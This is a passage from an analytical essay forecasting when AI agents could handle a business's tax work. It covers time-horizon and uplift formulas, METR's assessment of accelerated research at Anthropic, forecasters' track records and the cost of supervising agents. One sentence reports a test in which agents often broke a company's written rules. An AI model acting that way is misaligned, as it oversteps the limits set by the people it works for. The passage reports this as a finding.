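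Patel found this implausible. He doubted that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give that ability to machines, and he expected human-level learning on the job to take another 5 to 10 years. In a comment under *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Kokotajlo replied that the automated researchers only had to speed up the usual process, which could compress 5 to 15 years of work into 1 to 3. He added that thousands of copies could learn a job together by collecting experience and building their own practice environments, even if each learned slowly. This wouldn't work for tasks an AI can't repeat many times, such as fighting a war.

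The most relevant new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI helped with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

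With a steady twofold speedup, Patel's 5 to 10 years from December 2025 would end between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. Kokotajlo's date falls near the early end of that range. The calculation assumes that research on learning speeds up as much as everything else, but the measured gains are in general capability.

Companies' releases so far are closer to Kokotajlo's stopgap than to human learning. According to *AGI Progress Journal* (2026), xAI launched a test version of Grok 4.2 in February without publishing any benchmark results, and said its "rapid learning" design would improve every week. This arguably fulfills Patel's prediction that some company would release an early form of continual learning this year. However, weekly updates to a shared model still wouldn't teach it the details of one customer's work, such as who sends a particular podcast its invoices.

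For that, agents rely on notes and files, with mixed results. OpenAI's researchers report that agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's own research systems. Several teams have had fewer visitors to their help sessions this year, and one has stopped holding them. The agents must be getting a lot of company-specific knowledge from code and documents, more than Patel's saxophone comparison suggests. But over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours at OpenAI still needed a person to step in at least once. And as the *HANDBOOK.md* test showed, agents often break a company's rules even when they have them in writing.

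Taxes are due only once a year, so even a human manager gets little practice and depends on last year's file. An agent could have the same file, including the owner's corrections. None of these tests gives an agent the same firm's books for two consecutive years to see whether it repeats mistakes the owner corrected in the first year.

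## Calculating a date from task length and reliability

A forecaster can calculate a date for a particular job from the current time horizon, the length of the job, the success rate it requires and the doubling time. For Patel's taxes, the current horizon could be the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. If his week means 40 hours of work and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the only number left to choose is the required success rate.

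Suppose the owner wants an agent that gets the whole job right nine times out of ten. With a constant failure rate, the agent needs a 50% horizon of about 263 hours. That is 9.7 times the current horizon, or 3.3 doublings, which take about 12 months. The same steps give the other dates, counted from 20 November 2026:

| Success rate on the job | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
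|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 2 months (January 2027) | 4 months (March 2027) |
| 80% | 2.2 | 8 months (July 2027) | 15 months (March 2028) |
| 90% | 3.3 | 12 months (November 2027) | 23 months (October 2028) |
| 99% | 6.7 | 24 months (November 2028) | 47 months (October 2030) |

The last column uses the long-run trend that METR found in its original study.

These success rates are different from a forecaster's odds. Patel's even bet on 2028 means he thinks there is a 50% chance that a good enough agent will exist by then, not that the agent will get the taxes right half the time. His standard of a competent general manager implies a fairly high success rate, but he gave no number, and choosing 99% rather than 90% moves the date by at least a year.

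### Which input moves the date most?

The whole calculation fits in one formula:

$$T = D\left[\log_2\frac{L}{H_0} + \log_2\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} + \log_2 K\right]$$

$T$ is the wait in months, $D$ the doubling time, $L$ the length of the job, $H_0$ the current software horizon and $p$ the required success rate. $K$ is the software horizon divided by the office-work horizon, so $K = 10$ means horizons for office work are a tenth as long. The table above sets $K$ to 1, which assumes office work does not lag behind software.

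Everything inside the brackets enters the formula as a logarithm, so a job twice as long needs only one more doubling. The doubling time multiplies the whole sum, so it matters most for distant targets. Lengthening it from 3.6 to 7 months delays 50% success by two months and 99% success by almost two years.

Starting from the 12 months for 90% success, changing one input at a time has these effects:

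| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| The job takes 80 hours instead of 40 | 4 months |
| The true current horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 4 months |
| Success follows METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, not a constant failure rate | 9 months |
| Horizons double every 7 months | 11 months |
| The owner wants 99% success | 12 months |
| Office horizons are 10 times shorter than software horizons | 12 months |
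| Office horizons are 100 times shorter | 24 months |

The second row uses the largest error in human working times that ErnestScribbler considered. The choice of curve affects the wait more than this error does, especially at high success rates. For 99% success, the wait is 42 months with METR's curve instead of 24, because the agent would need a 50% horizon of roughly 40 working years.

The lag has the widest plausible range, so it can change the date the most. METR's 2025 comparison found that horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Setting the lag to 1, which assumes the two horizons are equal, gives plainly wrong results today. With a constant failure rate, an agent with the 27-hour software horizon should complete 96% of tasks that take a person 1.6 hours, the median length in *OSWORLD 2.0*. The best model on that test in September fully completed about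 45% of the tasks. If every task had the median length, that score would correspond to a horizon of about 1.4 hours, roughly a twentieth of the software horizon.

A twentyfold lag adds almost 16 months at the faster rate. The agent would then finish the tax job half the time by around May 2028 and 90% of the time by about March 2029. This correction is rough, because agents fail many of these workflows for reasons unrelated to length.

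The growth rate of the time horizon may carry over from software to office work better than its level does. When *OSWORLD 2.0* launched in June, the best model completed 20.6% of the tasks, which is a horizon of 0.7 hours by the same conversion. The horizon doubled in about three months. Two scores from different models and harnesses are weak evidence for a trend, but they don't suggest that agents are improving more slowly at office work than at software.

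Turning the formula round shows what Patel's date requires. By the end of 2028, just over 25 months after METR's measurement, an agent would finish the 40-hour job at these rates:

| Lag behind software | Horizons double every 3.6 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 92% |
| 10 times | 93% | 44% |
| 20 times | 86% | 19% |
| 100 times | 46% | Under 1% |

If task length keeps growing at its present pace, agents will probably meet the date with time to spare, unless the lag is close to the upper end of METR's 2025 estimate. If task length goes back to doubling every seven months, they will meet it only if there is almost no lag.

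### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes steady growth, which may not hold. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, as spending on reinforcement learning reached its limits. If horizons double every 3.6 months for one more year and every seven months after that, then, assuming no lag, 90% success still takes about 12 months, but 99% takes 35 months instead of 24.

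Recent growth in computer-use horizons may also have been unusually easy to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian found that, in software, 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of about 2 minutes. Computer-use horizons estimated from OSWorld scores crossed most or all of that range between July 2025 and August 2026. If the same is true of office tasks, recent progress there required little improvement in AI, and the next tenfold increase will take longer.

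Another assumption is that horizons at 90% and 99% grow as fast as those at 50%. METR expects this because the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar. But nobody has measured a 99% horizon, and if the slope of the success curve changed, the horizons would grow at different rates.

The starting point is also open to dispute. Naam compared an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September with OpenAI's central estimate for its own research tasks, which was 133 times shorter, at about 12 minutes. Going from 12 minutes to 40 hours takes 7.6 doublings, so an agent would reach 80% success on a 40-hour job in early 2029 at the faster rate and in 2031 at the slower one. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing much more slowly than the extrapolated one, which would make both dates too early.

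But part of Naam's gap comes from the extrapolation. Two months later, METR measured a *50%* horizon of 27 hours, which implies an 80% horizon of at most about nine hours if the failure rate is constant. The tasks had changed in between, but the extrapolated figure was probably about three times too high even for software. OpenAI's research tasks also differ from bookkeeping, so neither the 12 minutes nor the 27 hours measures performance on tax work.

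Finally, the formula treats the job as one unbroken piece of work. Ajeya Cotra, the METR forecaster who writes Planned Obsolescence, doubts that this holds for very long tasks. Several people can't usefully work together to debug one failing test, because each action depends on the one before. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and one that takes years nearly always consists of smaller projects. If every long project could be divided this way, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others carrying out the parts.

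Cotra thinks dividing a long project into pieces for agents probably won't fully work. Teams benefit when everyone understands the whole project, and dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and will keep at tedious work, so they could keep far more detailed records than any human team would. A METR colleague of hers has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the hours one person would need.

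The tax job divides fairly well into parts. One agent could reconcile each month while others look for receipts, if they all follow the same rules about which purchases count as business expenses. The 2,760-hour horizon that the formula gives for 99% success may therefore be far more than the job needs. Agents would only need to do each part reliably, with a check before the parts are combined.

### How long a horizon is long enough?

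The horizon required for the tax job follows from the job's length. A whole occupation has no single length, so a forecaster who wants to date its automation has to choose a threshold.

Kokotajlo used a threshold of this kind when he matched Patel's tax milestone to a superhuman coder and allowed less than an extra year in case taxes need month-long horizons. Going from a 40-hour work week to a 167-hour work month takes about two doublings, so his estimate holds if each doubling takes less than six months. At 3.6 months per doubling, the delay is about seven months.

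The match itself has proved less accurate. Models now usually equal or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, yet they complete fewer than half of the much shorter office workflows. Doing the taxes could still be easier than replacing every engineer at an AI company, since the job is narrow and the owner can check much of it. But progress towards a superhuman coder is a poor measure of how close an agent is to doing the taxes.

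Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have since built a detailed model to predict when a similar milestone will be reached. That milestone is the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The model forecasts growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It originally used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires.

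In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, shortened his to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved slightly more, from early 2032 to mid-2030.

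A plain exponential calculation shows how much each change matters. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026. Counting a working year as 2,000 hours:

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling time | Wait from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 68 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 49 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 43 months |

The new threshold sounds like the more dramatic change, but it saves only six months, compared with about 18 for the new doubling time.

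Even the shortest wait in the table ends in September 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. His model gives an earlier date largely because it allows superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If every doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the shortest wait would fall from 43 months to 27 and end in May 2028, and the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. This small change in the shape of the trend would be hard to measure, yet it affects the date more than tripling the required horizon does.

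Cotra's argument that long work can be divided is one reason to expect a superexponential trend. If year-long projects are collections of shorter ones, an agent that can do a month of work may need few new skills to do a year of it. The direct evidence is mixed. When METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a definite date. Growth has sped up since then. A superexponential trend would produce that, but so would a one-time increase in the growth rate after companies began to train heavily with reinforcement learning.

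### From time horizons to measured speed-up

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes two "huge weaknesses" that led the project to look for other methods. The first is that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is, and the answer can lead to vastly different predictions. The second is uncertainty about which horizon an automated coder needs, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. METR's tasks are clean and self-contained, so an agent could in principle have an enormous horizon on them and still need human engineers for everything else.

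They kept the horizon method but added two others, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. Each forecaster then gave the three methods his own weights. Uplift was their favourite. Its simplest version takes three numbers:

$$T = D_u \log_2\frac{u_A - 1}{u_0 - 1}$$

Here $u_0$ is today's uplift, $u_A$ is the uplift for an automated coder, and $D_u$ is the time in which $u - 1$ doubles. Subtracting 1 makes sense because an uplift of 1 means that AI saves no time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, 20 for an automated coder and a doubling time of five months. The part of the uplift above 1 therefore has to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

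The method makes the threshold less important. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the value in the project's full model, would delay the date by less than four months. But much of the uncertainty now lies in the estimate of today's uplift. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2030 if today's uplift is 1.04 and in September 2027 if it is 4.

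The doubling time relies heavily on the same surveys. Anthropic's employees reported uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo's group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newest model was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. A constant bias would distort the growth rate less than the level of uplift, but the bias could easily have increased as the models became more impressive.

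Experiments could eventually replace the surveys. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, which were released only months apart. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot covers a single, easily scored task and compares two models with each other, so it doesn't measure the uplift over working without AI. It does suggest that the fast growth in uplift employees report is at least partly real.

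All three of the project's methods gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues found this surprising and somewhat encouraging. It is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose many of the inputs and the same model turned each of them into a date. Their overall forecasts for the automated coder, if companies go as fast as is technically feasible, still differed by years:

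| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A similar measure would suit the tax job better than pass or fail. An owner could record how many hours they spend on the taxes with an agent, including time spent checking its work. If a 40-hour job falls to ten hours, the uplift is 4, even if the agent never produces a perfect return. At an uplift of 20, the owner would spend two hours, close to what Patel described. No such series of measurements seems to exist for bookkeeping.

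### How accurate have the forecasts been?

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how much a score can depend on the test. On 14 January, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon on METR's tasks, at 4 hours 49 minutes. In a Planned Obsolescence post that day, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case the recent faster growth continued.

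By March she thought this was far too low. METR estimated that 19 of the software engineering tasks in its set would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Her new guess for tasks like those was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

The November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's January median and far below her March guess. That figure alone isn't a fair test of the two forecasts, because METR had moved to harder tasks. Cotra had warned in January that measuring even 24 hours would require new tasks. Her March guess implied that horizons would double about every 3.4 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, close to the 3.6 months that METR later reported. She may well have been right about the old tasks, but they can't confirm or refute her guess because METR considers them unreliable above 16 hours.

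Most other forecasters have recently erred on the low side. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions from several groups, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, as did the general public. AI experts were closer but still too slow. Todd's examples include:

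| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon on METR's tasks | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| 80% horizon on METR's tasks | 6 hours by end of 2026 (Todd) | On track in October |
| FrontierMath, a test of hard maths problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

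Todd attributes his early errors mainly to uncertainty about whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the two trends, and the faster one continued. A forecaster who now averages 3.6 and 7 months would be making the same choice.

The errors were largest in mathematics, where a program can often check the answer. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

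Forecasts for 2025 were often too high. Cotra's predictions from December 2024 overestimated nearly every benchmark score but underestimated AI companies' combined annualised revenue, which reached about $30.5 billion rather than the $17 billion she expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, reported that their scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Greenblatt's fast scenario, an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, came true about half a year late.

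Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, on the quantities they could measure. By August the project put this at 70 to 90%. Such comparisons can depend on which version of a forecast is used. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in the central path of Lifland and Kokotajlo's original model, but at 0.66 times the pace in the curve they had published, which contained an error.

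Their model has since erred in the other direction. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) noted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive August version of the model assigned less than a 4% chance to the AI-driven speed-up that METR's November assessment of Anthropic implied.

According to Todd, the forecasters who were too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they were not far off. Reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Sholto Douglas is a researcher, not a company leader, but the same range of one to three times the stated period can be applied to his forecast for Patel's taxes. In May 2025 he gave a date 19 months away, which becomes a range from the end of 2026 to early 2030, with Patel's estimate of 2028 near the middle.

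The record for computer use and office work is much smaller. *AI 2027* predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise computer-using agents as personal assistants, for requests such as ordering a burrito, and that few people would use them. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this correct. However, the prediction was about products and customers, and it gave no rate of improvement that a forecaster could extend to longer jobs.

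Two of Cotra's other January forecasts are closer to tax work, because they involve writing to people, waiting for answers and keeping track of money. She gave an 80% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and a 20% chance that it could organise a wedding for 100. Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored both forecasts in August and called the party unclear. AI seemed to have every component needed, but Cotra knew of no documented case, perhaps because setting up the agent would take more effort than a party is worth. The wedding was clearly far off. She expected weak reliability and judgement to be a serious problem in a project that size, and thought she would have heard if an AI had planned one.

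In the same review, she found mathematics well ahead of her expectations and logistics roughly on track. A forecaster who corrects for the recent underestimates should therefore make a smaller correction for the taxes than for software or maths. A business owner has a stronger reason to pay for a good setup than parents planning a child's birthday, because the taxes are due every year.

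## From capable office agents to transformative AI

Today's agents could lead to transformative AI in two ways, which require very different things from a computer-use agent. On the research route, AI takes over AI research, progress accelerates, and the resulting models can do office work along with most other things. On the job-by-job route, companies hand over one kind of work after another as agents become reliable and cheap enough, and the economy changes as more kinds of work are automated.

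AI research happens mostly in code and on the command line, and many experiments return a score. An agent can be useful there without logging in to a bank's website or writing to a supplier. Agents could therefore speed up AI research while they are still mediocre at bookkeeping, then become excellent at bookkeeping soon after. An AI could even pass Karnofsky's test about the work of scientists while still failing Patel's tax job. The pace of the job-by-job route, by contrast, depends on how often agents finish complete workflows, what each run costs and how much time people spend checking the work.

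### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

The most important evidence for the research route comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated a roughly twofold speed-up, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, but this estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and the tax job is not well specified.

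The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

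Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

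The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to show rapid progress. But METR took no payment for the work, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. The public figures make some acceleration likely, but confidence that it is close to twofold depends more on METR's judgement of evidence that outsiders cannot see.

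Doubling the pace of AI progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), who took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth. To double the overall growth rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before if they used to supply half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two thirds.

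Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so extra labour helps less than proportionally. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which gives

$$\text{speed-up of algorithms} = \sqrt{\text{speed-up of labour}}$$

Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two- to threefold for the speed-up of algorithms, which requires a four- to ninefold speed-up of labour. She then raises the labour figure to about tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. This agreement means less than it appears to, because she assumes that the speed-up of algorithms is the square root of the speed-up of labour. If labour counted for two thirds instead of half, the labour range before her adjustment would be roughly three- to fivefold.

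### Superhuman AI researchers in 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts to earlier dates. They now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Before the assessment, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 range from 35 to 65%.

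The group took METR's estimate to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Its methods give these dates for the superhuman researcher:

| What the method extends | Date |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up of labour that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
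| The research speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods are not independent, because several rely on figures from Anthropic. They are also sensitive to the starting point. If the causes multiply, a twofold speed-up that is 80% due to AI implies an AI contribution of about 1.7 ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$). Starting from METR's speed-up of 1.4 for all developers, the same calculation gives 1.3. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, so a value of 1.3 would be little surprise. The full model's date also moves later if AI's contribution in May was 1.2, because its runs then have to show slower growth.

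Today's systems are still far from being superhuman researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) calls AI research fully automated when the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. Reaching that point within about a year would be remarkable, but so would a tenfold speed-up of labour. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which seems to fit the public evidence better than the AI Futures Project's "likely".

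### Why Patel changed his mind

Patel has shortened his timeline more than most. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible.

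Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In 2024, models could barely solve problems from a high-school competition. In 2026, one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord objected that AI is automating proof and shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replied that it had solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He argued that mathematicians want understanding, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains a better model. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields may therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. He cited Douglas's view that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did.

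One weakness of the analogy is that training recipes are harder to check than proofs. A computer can verify a proof with little compute, but testing a recipe takes a training run, and some recipes may help only at a large scale. An AI with many good ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them.

None of this requires today's agents to be good at office work, and Patel doesn't think they are. A reader who uses AI in his job wrote that he saw nothing like what Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered that models are worse than people at almost everything, and that their poor ability to learn limits them at work. He said that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor", but that it does basically everything far better than GPT-3. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between those two models.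 A few such years could turn a narrow system into a general one, just as earlier progress made narrow systems broader.

This reverses the doubts he expressed in December 2025 about what automated researchers could discover. It also changes how to interpret his tax forecast, because if he is right about 2030, an AI that learns on the job would probably arrive before 2032, the date for which he once gave even odds, and an agent could become competent at taxes as a by-product.

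### Would better AI research produce better bookkeepers?

The AI Futures Project's 35 to 65% estimate depends on a short wait between the superhuman researcher and AI that can do all white-collar work. METR's assessment measured progress towards automating AI research, not the length of that wait, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. People with later forecasts often accept that AI research will speed up, but expect the need for data from other fields to slow progress in those fields. Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, then changed his mind about what they implied.

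Patel answers the problem of data with a study he paid for, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and the use of model-generated text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without knowing any other field, so an automated researcher presumably could too.

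But that study covers pretraining, and much of an agent's skill at office work seems to come from practice environments. invertedpassion writes that companies hire experts to design these environments, some for workflows as narrow as buying a foreign company with borrowed money. Making such data is already a business worth about $10 billion. Agents can speed up the work, for instance by interviewing the experts, but someone still has to supply knowledge such as why a podcast's unusual payment counts as a business expense. Automated research would shorten this step most if it produced models that need far fewer examples.

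A shortage of computing power could also stop the acceleration earlier. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people often conflate: that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He considers METR's findings strong evidence for the first and moderate evidence for the second. In the loop he describes, better models supply more research labour, which adds to total research effort and so produces better models. A twofold speed-up driven by labour rules out the view that scarce computing power makes extra labour nearly useless, but the shortage could still limit progress later. Even without a runaway loop, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

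Tadepalli's second objection weakens even the moderate conclusion. He thinks that growth in the compute used for experiments probably drove part of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is a different quantity. If experiments received much more compute this year, the acceleration is not yet evidence that labour alone can double the pace.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the loop for a similar reason. Patel (2026) questioned him and Kokotajlo in late November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. An explosion driven by software alone would require better AIs to keep finding more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed stock of real data, through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this, and gives it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three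 years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. He expects weaknesses such as models' need for huge amounts of data to "melt away" once research accelerates.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by the end of 2027 AI systems will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If the loop dies out, further progress will presumably require more chips and more data from outside AI companies, which brings the question back to individual jobs.

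### What supervision costs

A company that considers handing over a job has to count the hours its own people will spend on checking and repair. Suppose the job takes a person $W$ hours, checking the agent's work takes $c$ hours, and the agent gets everything right with probability $p$. If a faulty result takes $r$ hours to repair, the expected human time is

$$C = c + (1-p)\,r$$

The agent saves time only if $C$ is less than $W$. In the worst ordinary case, the person has to throw the work away and start again, so $r = W$. The condition then becomes

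$$p > \frac{c}{W}$$

The agent's success rate must be higher than the share of the job that checking takes. For a 40-hour tax job in which any fault means starting again, the owner's expected hours are:

| Time to check | Agent right 50% of the time | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 24 | 8 | 4.4 |
| 20 hours | 40 | 24 | 20.4 |
| 36 hours | 56 | 40 | 36.4 |

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time saves nothing if its work takes 36 hours to check, while one that succeeds only half the time saves 16 hours if checking takes four. If an agent has a 90% success rate and its work takes 20 hours to check, raising the success rate to 99% would save the owner less than another four hours, while cutting the checking to four hours would save another 16. An agent that reliably flagged its doubtful entries could therefore be worth more than one that made fewer mistakes but did not flag them.

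The agent's success rate matters even less when faults are quick to fix. If a fix takes five hours, the agent saves time at a success rate of just over 20%, even with 36 hours of checking. Many faults in a tax return, such as a missing invoice, are quick to fix once the owner has found them.

An owner can also check less and accept some risk. Suppose a four-hour spot check catches 60% of faulty returns, while a 20-hour check catches all of them. With an agent that is right half the time, the full check is worth doing if a missed fault would cause more than 120 hours of trouble later. With an agent that is right 90% of the time, the threshold rises to 440 hours, so better agents give owners less reason to check thoroughly. A business that used the better agent and switched from the full check to the spot check would go from filing no faulty returns to filing one 4% of the time.

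The launch results from *OSWORLD 2.0* look poor once the price of a run is included. If a person earns $50 an hour, a 1.6-hour workflow costs $80 by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks, so if failed work is thrown away, the run and the checking together would have had to cost less than about $16 per attempt to save money. The run alone cost $72. MiniMax M3's run cost $2.40, but its 4.6% success rate would have left about a minute and a half for checking. Claude Opus 5's 44.3% success rate raises the limit to about $35. These estimates are somewhat too harsh because they ignore any half-finished work that a person could use.

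The same arithmetic explains why AI research can make use of unreliable agents. If a program can score each attempt in seconds, $c$ is almost zero and a company can keep trying. Twenty independent attempts with a 5% chance each will produce at least one success 64% of the time, and the company can use the scores to find it. It would be harder for a business owner to pick the correct tax return out of twenty attempts.

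### How companies use agents now

The clearest figures on agents doing complete work come from the AI companies' own research. Anthropic reports that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents per person each day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Few companies would spend that much per employee, and a small business wouldn't spend it on bookkeeping. The AI companies do because research progress is worth far more to them than the hours saved.

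People still do much of the supervision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude writes much of this code, and the engineer directs and reviews the work. Anthropic adds that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code rather than quality.

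An older experiment shows why companies should measure the hours instead of asking employees how much time they save. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. The trial used models from early 2025, so the result is surely out of date for today's models. But people may still misjudge how much time they save, which would be easy to do with tax work, where checking is spread over many short sessions.

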